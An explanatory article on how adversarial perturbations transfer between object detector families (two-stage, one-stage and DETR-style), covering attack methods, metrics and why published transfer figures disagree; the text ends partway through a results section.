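# Adversarial transfer between two-stage, one-stage and DETR-style object detectors: what has been measured and what explains it

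## How do the detector families differ, and what does it mean for a perturbation to transfer?

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and returns a rectangular box for each, with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the image's pixels that makes the detector miss objects, label them wrongly or report objects that are not there. The change can be too faint for a person to notice.

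An attacker computes a perturbation using a detector, and the perturbed image will often mislead other detectors too, including some whose workings the attacker knows nothing about. This is called transfer, and its strength varies widely between pairs of detectors. Whether differences in design explain weak transfer depends partly on how much the designs have in common.

### One photograph, four designs

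Take a street scene of 1000 by 600 pixels with a parked car, a cyclist and a few pedestrians.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard two-stage detector. A backbone, which is a convolutional network (VGG-16 in their larger model), turns the photograph into a feature map. This is a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers that summarises the pixels around it. A small network, the region proposal network or RPN, then slides over the grid. At each position it starts from nine anchors, predefined reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor it outputs a score for whether the box contains an object or background, and four numbers that shift and stretch the box.

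That makes roughly 20,000 boxes, many of them on the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one too much, leaving about 2,000 proposals. At test time, up to 300 of the highest-scoring proposals go to the second stage, which pools the features under each one to a fixed size, assigns a class and refines the box. A final round of NMS removes the remaining duplicates.

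*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) drops the second stage. Its detector resizes the image to 300 by 300 pixels and runs it through VGG-16 and some extra layers, producing progressively coarser feature maps. Six of these maps have anchors, 8,732 in all. For each anchor, SSD outputs four box offsets and a score for each class, including background. NMS then removes duplicate boxes within each class. Liu and colleagues call SSD "very similar" to the RPN, but SSD classifies objects directly, whereas the RPN only separates them from background and leaves classification to a later stage.

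YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) follows the same plan with its own backbone, Darknet-53. A 416-by-416 input gives grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells with three anchors per cell (*YOLOv1 to YOLOv10*, 2024), or 10,647 boxes in total. Each box carries four coordinates, one objectness score and a score for each of the 80 classes in the COCO benchmark. In training, SSD teaches every anchor that overlaps the car by more than a set threshold to report it, whereas YOLOv3 assigns the car to the single best anchor and exempts the other well-placed anchors from any penalty.

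Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS predict from points. *LipSSD* (2026) describes FCOS as using five feature maps, with positions 8 to 128 pixels apart depending on the map. At each position, FCOS predicts class scores, the distances to the four sides of a box, and a "centre-ness" value that estimates whether the position lies near the middle of an object. NMS follows as before.

CenterNet (Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl, *Objects as Points*, 2019) represents the car by the centre of its box alone. The network outputs one heatmap per class, and the heatmap's peaks become the detections (*Rapid Object Annotation*, 2024). Picking peaks replaces NMS, and the features at each peak give the size of the box. A different 2019 detector, by Duan and colleagues, is also called CenterNet, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and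 colleagues, 2026) lists that one among the anchor-free designs.

DETR, short for detection transformer, detects objects without anchors or proposals. In Carion, Massa and colleagues' *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), a ResNet backbone reduces the street scene to a grid with one position for every 32 pixels in each direction, or a little under 600 positions for this photograph. A transformer encoder lets every position exchange information with every other. A decoder then combines each of 100 object queries with the encoder's output and the other queries. The object queries are vectors learned in training and are the same for every image. Each query produces one prediction, either a class with a box or "no object".

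What stops several queries from all reporting the car is the way DETR learns. Training pads the list of true objects with "no object" entries to the number of queries, $N$, and pairs true objects with predictions one to one at the lowest total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}(y_i, \hat{y}_{\sigma(i)})$$

Here $y_i$ is a true object, $\hat{y}_{\sigma(i)}$ is the prediction that $\sigma$ pairs with it, and the cost depends on the predicted class probability and on how well the boxes agree. If a second query predicts the same car, it is left unmatched, and the loss trains it to predict "no object". Carion and colleagues tested this by adding NMS after each decoder layer. NMS improved the first layer's output, where the queries have not yet interacted enough to avoid duplicates, but slightly worsened the last layer's.

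| Detector | Starting points | Candidates | Object or background? | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Anchors, then proposals | About 20,000 anchors, up to 300 proposals | Separate score in the RPN, background class in the second stage | NMS in both stages |
| SSD | Anchors | 8,732 | Background class | NMS |
| YOLOv3 | Anchors | 10,647 | Separate score | NMS |
| FCOS | Points | One per position on five maps | Class scores, with centre-ness as a weight | NMS |
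| CenterNet | Centre points | One per heatmap position and class | Height of the heatmap | Peak picking |
| DETR | Learned queries | 100 | "No object" class | One-to-one matching in training |

All six have a backbone, which makes up much of the network. In the DETR that Carion and colleagues compared with Faster R-CNN, 23.5 million of the 41.3 million parameters are in the ResNet-50 backbone. The families differ in the detection head, the part that turns feature maps into boxes and class scores. Even the heads are not sharply distinct, since an RPN is close to a one-stage detector with a single class.

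The usual labels also overlap. Winter and colleagues count YOLOv4 as anchor-based and YOLOX as anchor-free, and YOLOv10 (2024) does not use NMS, so "YOLO" is a vague label without a version number. Sparse R-CNN has two stages but no predefined anchors. A Faster R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone is a transformer-based detector in one sense and a classic two-stage detector in another. Winter and colleagues classify DETR as an anchor-free one-stage detector, whereas *FlightScope* (2024), a comparison of aircraft detectors, places it outside both the one-stage and two-stage classes. DETR and its descendants need their own family here because set-based decoding is among the possible explanations for resistance.

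### Perturbations, budgets and losses

Training lowers a detector's loss, a number that measures its errors, by adjusting the network's weights $\theta$. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image. For an image $x$ with true boxes and labels $y$, Winter and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, \theta, y), \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}$$

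where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ its budget. The condition on the right caps the change to any single pixel value. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the attacker may alter every colour value in the street scene, but none by more than 8 levels. Adversarial patches work under a different constraint: they may change pixels freely, but only inside a limited area.

A classifier has one kind of error to exploit. A detector has several, and Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give the typical loss as a weighted sum of three terms:

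$$L_{\text{det}} = \lambda_{\text{cls}} L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}} L_{\text{loc}} + \lambda_{\text{obj}} L_{\text{obj}}$$

In the form that Winter and colleagues use, the terms are

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\sum_{i \in O} \sum_{c=1}^{C} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat{p}_i^{(c)}$$

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} \text{SmoothL1}\big(b_i^{(j)} - \hat{b}_i^{(j)}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{obj}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[o_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\big]$$

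The classification term compares the predicted class probabilities $\hat{p}$ with the true class. The localisation term compares the predicted centre, width and height with the true ones using SmoothL1, which grows with the square of a small error and in proportion to a large one. The objectness term compares the predicted confidence $\hat{o}$ that a box holds any object with the true value $o$, which is 1 or 0. The classification and localisation terms cover only the set $O$ of boxes that training has assigned to real objects, while the objectness term covers all $N$ candidates, including boxes on empty road.

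Few detectors match this template exactly. YOLOv3 has all three terms. Faster R-CNN has objectness and localisation terms in the RPN, then classification and localisation terms in the second stage. SSD and DETR have no objectness term because "background" or "no object" is one of their classes. An attack that lowers objectness scores to make the car vanish, or raises them to fabricate cars, needs a substitute for those scores on detectors that lack them. Attacks with the same name can therefore involve slightly different computations on different detectors.

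The simplest way to raise the loss is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves each pixel by the whole budget in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}}(x, \theta, y)\big)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

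$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{det}}(x^t, \theta, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than a single-step attack on the detector it runs on, because a single gradient describes the loss only near the starting image.

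Detector design affects this calculation in a few ways. Ren and colleagues describe a joint training scheme for Faster R-CNN that treats the proposal coordinates as fixed and ignores their gradient. Gradients taken from such an implementation therefore leave out how changing a pixel would move a proposal. In DETR, an attack on the full loss has to redo the one-to-one matching at each step, because the best pairing can change as the predictions change. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) adapted FGSM and PGD to DETR using the class loss and leaving out the box losses.

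### Source, target and transfer

The attacker computes the perturbation on a source detector, or surrogate, and then gives the perturbed image to a target detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the target's weights and gradients, so the source and target are the same network. Some black-box attacks, which lack this access, send the target many queries and learn from its outputs, but a pure transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to raise the source's loss $L_S(x+\delta, \theta_S, y)$, and the perturbation transfers to the extent that the target, with different weights $\theta_T$, also errs on $x+\delta$. How large an error counts depends on the metric, such as the accuracy the target loses or the share of objects on which the attack succeeds.

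Same-family transfer is between detectors of one design family, such as a DETR with a ResNet-50 and a DETR with a ResNet-101. Cross-family transfer is between detectors of different families, such as DETR and Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues call these intra-network and cross-network transfer. Results may also differ by direction, so transfer from SSD to Faster R-CNN has to be measured separately from transfer from Faster R-CNN to SSD.

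A detector's family determines only its head. Two DETRs may have different backbones, while a DETR and a Faster R-CNN may both use a ResNet-50 initialized from the same pre-trained weights. Strong transfer within a family might therefore be due to a shared training recipe, and weak transfer between families might be due to different backbones.

### What could make a detector resist?

Three features of the head are candidates.

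Region proposals might protect Faster R-CNN against perturbations made on a one-stage detector, because a perturbation must corrupt either the proposals or their classification, and a one-stage source supplies gradients for neither. In a test without any attack, Ren and colleagues discarded the RPN's scores and passed randomly chosen proposals to an already trained second stage. On PASCAL VOC 2007, mean average precision (mAP, the standard accuracy score) fell from 55.1% to 44.6% with 100 proposals, but only from 56.3% to 55.8% with 1,000. So a two-stage detector can stay accurate despite bad scores if enough proposals reach the second stage. However, an attack also corrupts the features, which both stages share.

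Dense anchor heads could make transfer harder or easier. SSD trains several overlapping anchors to detect the same car, and one surviving box is enough for a detection, so the attacker has to suppress them all. If this redundancy protects a detector, YOLOv3 should be less protected than SSD, because it trains only one anchor per object. But SSD, YOLOv3 and the RPN all score anchors over a grid, and a perturbation that exploits this might transfer among them and fail on FCOS or DETR.

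With set-based decoding, each DETR prediction draws on the whole image and on the other queries. Winter and colleagues describe Daedalus, an attack that shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS lets through a mass of false detections. DETR has no NMS step for such an attack to exploit. Most attacks simply raise the loss, however, and the lack of NMS is a much weaker reason to expect DETR to resist those.

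The rival explanations do not involve the head. A perturbation reaches the head only through the backbone, so it may damage the features of two detectors with similar backbones in similar ways, even if their heads differ. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage ones. They attribute this to Faster R-CNN's features having a smaller receptive field than YOLOv4's, meaning that each feature depends on a smaller part of the image. Receptive field size is mostly a property of the layers before the head, so a one-stage detector could have a small receptive field too.

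Training data, augmentation, schedule and clean accuracy may also affect measured transfer. A target with low clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose in absolute terms, but may still lose a larger share of it. The choice of attack may matter too. An attack that overfits to the source's output layer could transfer badly to any other head, while one that distorts the backbone's features might transfer easily between the same two detectors.

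Separating these causes requires pairs of detectors that differ in only one respect, and such pairs are scarce. Carion and colleagues come fairly close with their comparison of DETR and a strengthened Faster R-CNN. Both detectors use a ResNet-50, have about the same number of parameters and score 42.0 average precision on COCO. But Faster R-CNN trained for 109 epochs (passes over the training images) with one optimiser and DETR for 500 with another, and only Faster R-CNN had a feature pyramid. DETR also scores higher on large objects (61.1 against 53.4) and lower on small ones (20.5 against 26.6). A gap in transfer between these two could come from the decoder, the training schedule or the feature pyramid.

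## How is transfer between detectors measured, and why do published figures disagree?

Researchers measure transfer by comparing a target detector's results on clean and perturbed images. They differ in how they score those results, how large a perturbation they allow and what image size they feed to the detector, so two papers can report different figures for the same pair of detectors without either being wrong. These differences may also explain part of a reported gap between detector families.

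### Accuracy scores and relative drops

Most comparisons use mAP. The calculation starts from the intersection over union (IoU) of a predicted box and a true box, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. A prediction is correct if its class is right and its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Going down the predictions for one class from the most to the least confident gives a running precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) and a running recall (the share of true objects found so far). As Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, define it, average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision $p_c(r)$ over a set $R$ of equally spaced recall levels, and mAP is the mean over the $C$ classes:

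$$\text{AP}_c = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} p_c(r), \qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{AP}_c$$

AP and mAP mean different things in different papers. Winter and colleagues report mAP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. Nazeri and colleagues report AP, which follows the COCO convention of averaging over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Nguyen and colleagues use "AP" for the score at one threshold and "mAP" for the average over several. DETR's score of 42.0 on COCO, which Nazeri and colleagues write as 0.420, is therefore not comparable with the 80.3 that Winter and colleagues report for it on PASCAL VOC 2007.

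The IoU threshold also affects what counts as damage. Suppose a perturbation shifts the box around a parked car until its IoU with the true box is 0.62. At a threshold of 0.5, the detection still counts as correct. Under the COCO convention, it passes at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 and fails at the other seven thresholds. An attack that mainly displaces boxes will therefore look much weaker in a paper that uses 0.5 than in one that uses the COCO convention.

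The relative mAP drop puts detectors with different clean scores on one scale:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}} - \text{mAP}_{\text{adv}}}{\text{mAP}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Nazeri and colleagues report a "robustness score", $\text{AP}_{\text{adv}}/\text{AP}_{\text{clean}}$, which is one minus the relative drop in AP. Absolute and relative drops can rank two detectors in opposite orders. A detector that falls from 80 to 60 AP loses more points than one that falls from 40 to 25, but its relative drop is smaller (25% versus 37.5%).

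A fall in mAP does not show which kind of error caused it. Winter and colleagues therefore add two scores. AP<sub>loc</sub> is average precision with all classes merged into one, so only the boxes matter. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of true objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. They ran EBAD, an attack designed to make detectors mislabel objects, directly against YOLOv3. YOLOv3's mAP fell by 74.5% and its CSR by 51.0%, but its AP<sub>loc</sub> fell by only 19.5% because it was still finding most of the objects.

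### What counts as a successful attack?

Attack success rate (ASR) has no standard definition. For attacks that make objects vanish, Chow and colleagues start from the objects that the detector finds in the clean image and count how many have no matching box in the perturbed one:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{vanish}} = \frac{\text{clean-image detections with no box at IoU} \geq t \text{ after the attack}}{\text{all clean-image detections}}$$

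Their success rate for fabrication attacks is the share of images in which the detector returns more objects than before. For mislabelling, it is the share of clean-image detections that keep their box but change to the attacker's chosen label. Other papers count whole images. According to Nguyen and colleagues, DPAttack counts as successful only if it suppresses every box in an image. Winter and colleagues write that EBAD counts as successful if one chosen object gets the chosen wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3.

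Suppose a detector finds a car, a cyclist and three pedestrians in a clean image of a street. An attacker tries to make it label the car "bus". After the attack, the detector returns only one box, correctly placed around the car and labelled "bus".

| Criterion | Score for this image |
|---|---|
| Vanishing (Chow and colleagues) | 80%: four of five objects gone |
| Vanishing (DPAttack) | 0%: one box remains |
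| Fabrication (Chow and colleagues) | 0%: fewer objects than before |
| Mislabelling (Chow and colleagues) | 20%: one of five objects |
| Mislabelling (EBAD) | 100%: the chosen object has the chosen label |

Most success rates also depend on a confidence threshold, below which the detector discards a box. If an attack lowers the car's score from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector misses the car at a threshold of 0.5 but still reports it at 0.3. Average precision is less sensitive to the threshold because it depends on how the predictions are ranked by score, and the car may keep its rank. The threshold can vary even within one study, as Winter and colleagues note of ASC, another vanishing attack, which uses a different threshold for each detector.

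Papers also define false positive rates differently. Winter and colleagues divide false detections by all detections, whereas Nguyen and colleagues divide them by all negative examples, which are hard to count because almost any empty rectangle could be one.

### The transfer rate, and how it can exceed 100%

A drop in the target's accuracy does not show how strong the perturbation was to begin with. Nazeri and colleagues, in their December 2024 paper, therefore divide the target's loss by the source's loss on the same images. For a source $S$ and a target $T$:

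$$\text{TR}_{T,S} = \frac{\text{AP}^{T}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}^{T}_{\text{adv}(S)}}{\text{AP}^{S}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AP}^{S}_{\text{adv}(S)}}$$

Here $\text{adv}(S)$ means that the attacker computed the perturbation on $S$. At 100%, the target loses as many points of AP as the source.

Transfer rates can exceed 100%, even though the perturbation was tuned to the source, because the attack raises a loss function that is only indirectly related to AP. A crude attack may also be much weaker than the worst perturbation for its own source. For example, Nazeri and colleagues ran FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.05$ on DETR-R50-DC5, a DETR whose backbone keeps a finer grid in its last stage. Its AP on COCO fell from 0.433 to 0.309, a drop of 0.124. The transfer rate to the ordinary DETR-R50 was 107.5%, which implies a drop of about 0.133. FGSM computed on DETR-R50 itself lowered that detector's AP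 by 0.127, slightly less than the transferred perturbation did.

The target may also have more accuracy to lose than the source. On KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, the same attack halved the AP of DETR-R50-DC5 from 0.352 to 0.176. The transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 105.9%, which means it lost about 0.186 AP. This was only about a third of its initial 0.553. If it had lost half, as the source did, the rate would have been 157%. Nazeri and colleagues note that rates to Faster R-CNN are higher on KITTI than on COCO and suggest a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Some of the increase could be due to dividing absolute losses, which gives a more accurate target a higher rate for the same relative drop.

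The strength of the attack on the source detector also matters. The table below shows their COCO results for perturbations made on DETR-R50, whose clean AP is 0.420. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that causes a wrong classification, and the constant $c$ sets the weight on causing the wrong classification. The last row is an attack that Nazeri and colleagues designed for DETR using losses from its intermediate decoder layers. Faster R-CNN's AP loss is the source's AP loss multiplied by the transfer rate.

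| Attack | DETR-R50 AP after attack | DETR-R50 loss | Transfer rate | Faster R-CNN loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM ($\epsilon = 0.05$) | 0.293 | 0.127 | 66.9% | 0.085 |
| PGD ($\epsilon = 0.03$) | 0.095 | 0.325 | 54.8% | 0.178 |
| Carlini-Wagner ($c = 3$) | 0.105 | 0.315 | 66.7% | 0.210 |
| DETR-specific attack | 0.084 | 0.336 | 43.5% | 0.146 |

Of the four attacks, FGSM has the highest transfer rate but lowers Faster R-CNN's AP the least. Carlini-Wagner has almost the same rate but lowers AP about two and a half times as much. Even the DETR-specific attack, which has the lowest rate, does more damage than FGSM. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that FGSM transfers best across architectures, perhaps because a single step depends less on gradients peculiar to DETR. That conclusion is reasonable if transfer means the proportion of damage that carries over, but the last column shows which attack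 most endangers Faster R-CNN.

The paper gives Faster R-CNN's clean AP for KITTI but not for COCO, which leaves its relative drops in this table unknown.

### Two versions of YOLOv3

If differences in detection heads explain weak transfer, a perturbation should transfer well between two detectors with the same architecture. Winter and colleagues tested this in February 2026 by comparing the YOLOv3 in TOG's code with the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used detector library. They used TOG (targeted objectness gradient), a family of attacks from 2020 that takes repeated signed-gradient steps, much like PGD.

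| TOG version | TOG's YOLOv3 (mAP) | MMDetection's YOLOv3 (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Mislabelling, most likely wrong class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, least likely class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The untargeted attack removed almost all of one YOLOv3 model's accuracy and about a fifth of the other's. The formula above gives a transfer rate of about 21% for this attack and between about 10% and 18% for the other versions. These rates are far lower than those from DETR to Faster R-CNN, but the comparison is rough because the attacks, datasets and accuracy scores differ.

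Winter and colleagues trained the MMDetection version on COCO but do not state the training data of the other version. The weights differ and preprocessing may too, so the test cannot identify the cause. It does show that a weak result between families is hard to interpret without a result within the family for the same attack. For example, a 20% transfer rate from YOLOv3 to DETR would not be evidence of an effect specific to transformers if the rate from YOLOv3 to YOLOv3 were also 20%.

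### Does the perturbation survive resizing?

Detectors often resize an image before processing it. A perturbation computed on the resized image fits that grid of pixels, and another resize can blur it. For example, if the perturbation raises one pixel by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, shrinking the image by averaging the two cancels the change.

Winter and colleagues found a severe case of this with AFOG, a 2025 attack that learns which regions of an image to concentrate on. They ran it against DETR with full access to the detector. AFOG cut DETR's mAP from 80.3 on clean images to 13.23 on perturbed images at the size the attack used, but mAP recovered to 66.56 when they resized the perturbed images to their original dimensions. The source and target were the same network, so a change of architecture can't explain why the attack weakened. If the target had been a Faster R-CNN, readers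 could easily have mistaken the attack's weakness for resistance in the detector. Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG from their benchmark because of this sensitivity to resizing.

Chow and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about TOG in 2020. They made perturbations for Faster R-CNN at 600 by 600 pixels and tested the same detector at other sizes:

| Input size | Clean mAP | mAP under TOG |
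|---|---|---|
| 300 | 65.33 | 50.15 |
| 400 | 67.85 | 29.50 |
| 500 | 68.00 | 15.07 |
| 600 (source size) | 67.37 | 2.64 |
| 700 | 67.91 | 6.84 |
| 800 | 67.76 | 3.86 |

TOG remained almost as effective when the images were enlarged, but weakened steadily as they shrank. The pattern was similar for YOLOv3 over a narrower range of sizes. A perturbation made at 416 pixels left YOLOv3 with 0.56 mAP at that size, 12.16 at 480 and 25.26 at 352. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference between enlarging and shrinking to the fine detail that shrinking removes. They chose nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies pixel values instead of blending them, because they found it preserved the perturbation better.

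The AFOG and TOG results are probably closer than they look. PASCAL VOC photographs are usually about 500 pixels on their longer side, and DETR's standard preprocessing enlarges them, so returning an AFOG image to its original size would normally shrink it. TOG reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 23% at half the source size, and AFOG reduced DETR's by 17% after resizing.

Attacks differ in how well they survive resizing. RAP, which targets Faster R-CNN's region proposal network, reduced the detector to 4.78 mAP at 600 pixels, but even enlarging the images to 700 pixels brought it up to 53.21. A table that compares attacks across detectors with different input sizes therefore partly measures how well the attacks survive resizing.

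### Equal budgets that are not equal

Two attacks with $\epsilon = 10$ can change an image by different amounts. Winter and colleagues found this by measuring the images that three attacks produced: EBAD, which combines several source detectors; CAA, the context-aware attack, which also changes the labels of objects that tend to appear together; and OSFD, or object-aware significant feature distortion, which disturbs the source detector's intermediate features.

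| Attack | What $\epsilon$ limits | Mean largest pixel change | $L_2$ distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, $\epsilon = 10$ | The finished perturbation | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, $\epsilon = 10$ | Each step of the attack | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, $\epsilon = 5$ | A nominal limit that the result exceeds | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |

The largest pixel change is given on a scale of 0 to 255. The $L_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so it grows when many pixels change a little. LPIPS compares the two images' features in a trained network and is meant to track how different they look to a person.

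With the same stated $\epsilon$, CAA's largest pixel change is more than four times EBAD's, yet the two have similar $L_2$ and LPIPS values. OSFD has the smallest pixel change in the table but roughly twice EBAD's $L_2$ distance and nearly twice its LPIPS. Which attack had the larger budget therefore depends on the measure. Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS, and by that measure OSFD succeeded in their transfer tests with a more visible perturbation than its pixel limit suggests. They judged LPIPS values below 0.2 hard to see by looking at examples, without a study of human viewers.

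The four attacks in the DETR table also have unequal perturbation budgets. In Nazeri and colleagues' version of PGD, $\epsilon$ is the size of each step, and a separate limit caps the total change at 10 of 255 levels. FGSM takes one step of 0.05, which is nearly 13 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. FGSM therefore allowed a larger change than PGD but did less damage. Carlini-Wagner has no fixed limit on the total change.

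An attack can also look like a better method because it changes the image more. Chow and colleagues found that an attack called UEA transferred from Faster R-CNN better than TOG did, and they attribute this to UEA's greater distortion. UEA's largest pixel change was 0.343 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for TOG.

### Clean accuracy, backbones and access

Suppose two studies agree on the score, image size and budget. The detectors they compare may still differ in ways that affect the result.

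Clean accuracy is one. A relative drop adjusts for it by simple division, which assumes that a strong detector and a weak one should lose the same share. Nguyen and colleagues propose borrowing "effective robustness" from research on image classifiers. It first estimates how a detector with a given clean score normally performs under attack, and then measures how far a particular detector departs from that estimate:

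$$\rho_{\text{eff}}(f) = \text{perf}_{\text{adv}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{perf}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\text{perf}$ is the accuracy of detector $f$, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many detectors. The idea suits this problem well, but a reliable curve needs more detectors than most transfer studies include. Winter and colleagues tested seven, and Chow and colleagues tested five in their main transfer comparison. Success rates also depend on clean accuracy, though less obviously. When the rate is calculated only over objects that the target found in the clean image, a weak detector is scored on fewer objects, and probably on easier ones.

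Differences in backbone are harder to adjust for. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR share a ResNet-50, but YOLOv3 uses Darknet-53, YOLOX uses CSPNet, and Mask R-CNN and DINO (a later relative of DETR) use Swin transformers of different sizes. DINO, the most resistant of the seven, also has the highest clean mAP, at 89.6. No correction to the metric can show how much of its resistance comes from its decoder, its Swin-L backbone or its training.

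The attacker's access to the target also varies. EBAD normally queries the target detector and uses the loss it returns to refine the perturbation, so its published success rates may partly reflect this feedback. In their transfer tests, Winter and colleagues let EBAD query only a detector that was already one of its sources. In the same benchmark, CAA used both Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as sources, so its results on those two detectors are white-box, even though they appear in the same column as results on unseen detectors.

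Transfer labelled "cross-model" can be between detectors of the same family. Nguyen and colleagues use the label for transfer between SSD and YOLO, which are both one-stage detectors, and between SSD and the two-stage Faster R-CNN. Test sets vary from full benchmarks to small samples and private collections. Tables can also contain plain errors. In Winter and colleagues' breakdown of localisation and classification, the rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, although the two detectors have different mAP values elsewhere in the paper.

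### A checklist for reading a transfer table

- Find the source's own loss. A high transfer rate from a weak attack may mean little damage.
- Look for the target's clean score, and work out the relative drop if the paper gives only absolute losses.
- Check the IoU threshold and, for ASR, the exact definition of success and the confidence threshold.
- Compare measured perturbation sizes instead of the stated $\epsilon$.
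- Check whether anyone resized the image between the attack and the test, and in which direction.
- Separate targets that the attack used or queried from those it never touched.
- Look for a same-family result with the same attack, ideally between two independently trained copies of one detector.
- Before crediting the detection head, compare the backbones and training data.

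## How well do perturbations cross between Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO?

Measured transfer ranges from almost none to almost total. In a 2020 experiment, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN reduced an SSD's mAP by less than 1% of its original value. In a 2026 experiment, perturbations made on RetinaNet reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP by 99%. RetinaNet is a one-stage detector that scores a dense grid of anchors, much as SSD does. Transfer between detectors of the same family also varies widely.

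### Five detectors on PASCAL VOC

Chow and colleagues tested four attacks on five detectors in 2020, using the 4,952 PASCAL VOC test images. Two of the detectors are YOLOv3 models with 416-pixel inputs, one with the Darknet-53 backbone (YOLOv3-D) and one with the lighter MobileNetV1 (YOLOv3-M). The other three have a VGG16 backbone. They are SSD300 and SSD512, named after their input sizes, and a Faster R-CNN with 600-pixel inputs.

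The attacks optimise different things:

- TOG, in the untargeted version used here, raises the objectness, box and class losses together. The same group, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, had introduced it with ten steps and a limit of about 8 levels out of 255 per pixel.
- DAG (dense adversary generation) picks a random wrong label for each region proposal and raises that label's score above the correct one. It first loosens NMS in the RPN so that more proposals survive to be attacked.
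- RAP (robust adversarial perturbation) attacks the RPN, lowering its objectness scores and displacing its boxes.
- UEA (unified and efficient adversary) trains a generator network whose perturbations push the backbone's features towards a random pattern, and adds DAG's loss on the proposals.

DAG, RAP and UEA all need an RPN, so Faster R-CNN is their only source detector. The table gives each target's mAP in percent. Bold marks results where the source and target are the same detector.

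| Attack and source | YOLOv3-D | YOLOv3-M | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| TOG, YOLOv3-D | **0.56** | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| TOG, YOLOv3-M | 74.62 | **0.43** | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.10 |
| TOG, SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | **0.86** | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| TOG, SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | **0.74** | 35.98 |
| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | **2.64** |
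| UEA, Faster R-CNN | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 | **18.07** |
| RAP, Faster R-CNN | 81.80 | 69.45 | 75.77 | 76.84 | **4.78** |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 | **3.56** |

TOG perturbations made on Faster R-CNN barely affected the other detectors. SSD300 lost 0.4% of its mAP, SSD512 lost 2%, and the two YOLOv3 models lost about 5% each. Perturbations made on the SSDs transferred much better. Faster R-CNN lost 47% of its mAP to those from SSD512, and the YOLOv3 models lost between 32% and 40% to those from either SSD.

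The same-family figures make this more surprising. The two YOLOv3 models have the same design and input size but different backbones, and perturbations made on one reduced the other's accuracy by only 11% and 16%. Those drops are well below what perturbations from either SSD caused in the same two models, and close to the one-fifth drop that Winter and colleagues measured between their own two YOLOv3 models. The SSDs share a backbone, and perturbations from SSD300 reduced SSD512's accuracy by 51%, while those from SSD512 reduced SSD300's by 24%.

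Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN transferred poorly to the other detectors, but Faster R-CNN was not resistant to perturbations made on them. Those from YOLOv3-D reduced its mAP by 18%, slightly more than the drop for the other YOLOv3 and more than twice the drop for either SSD.

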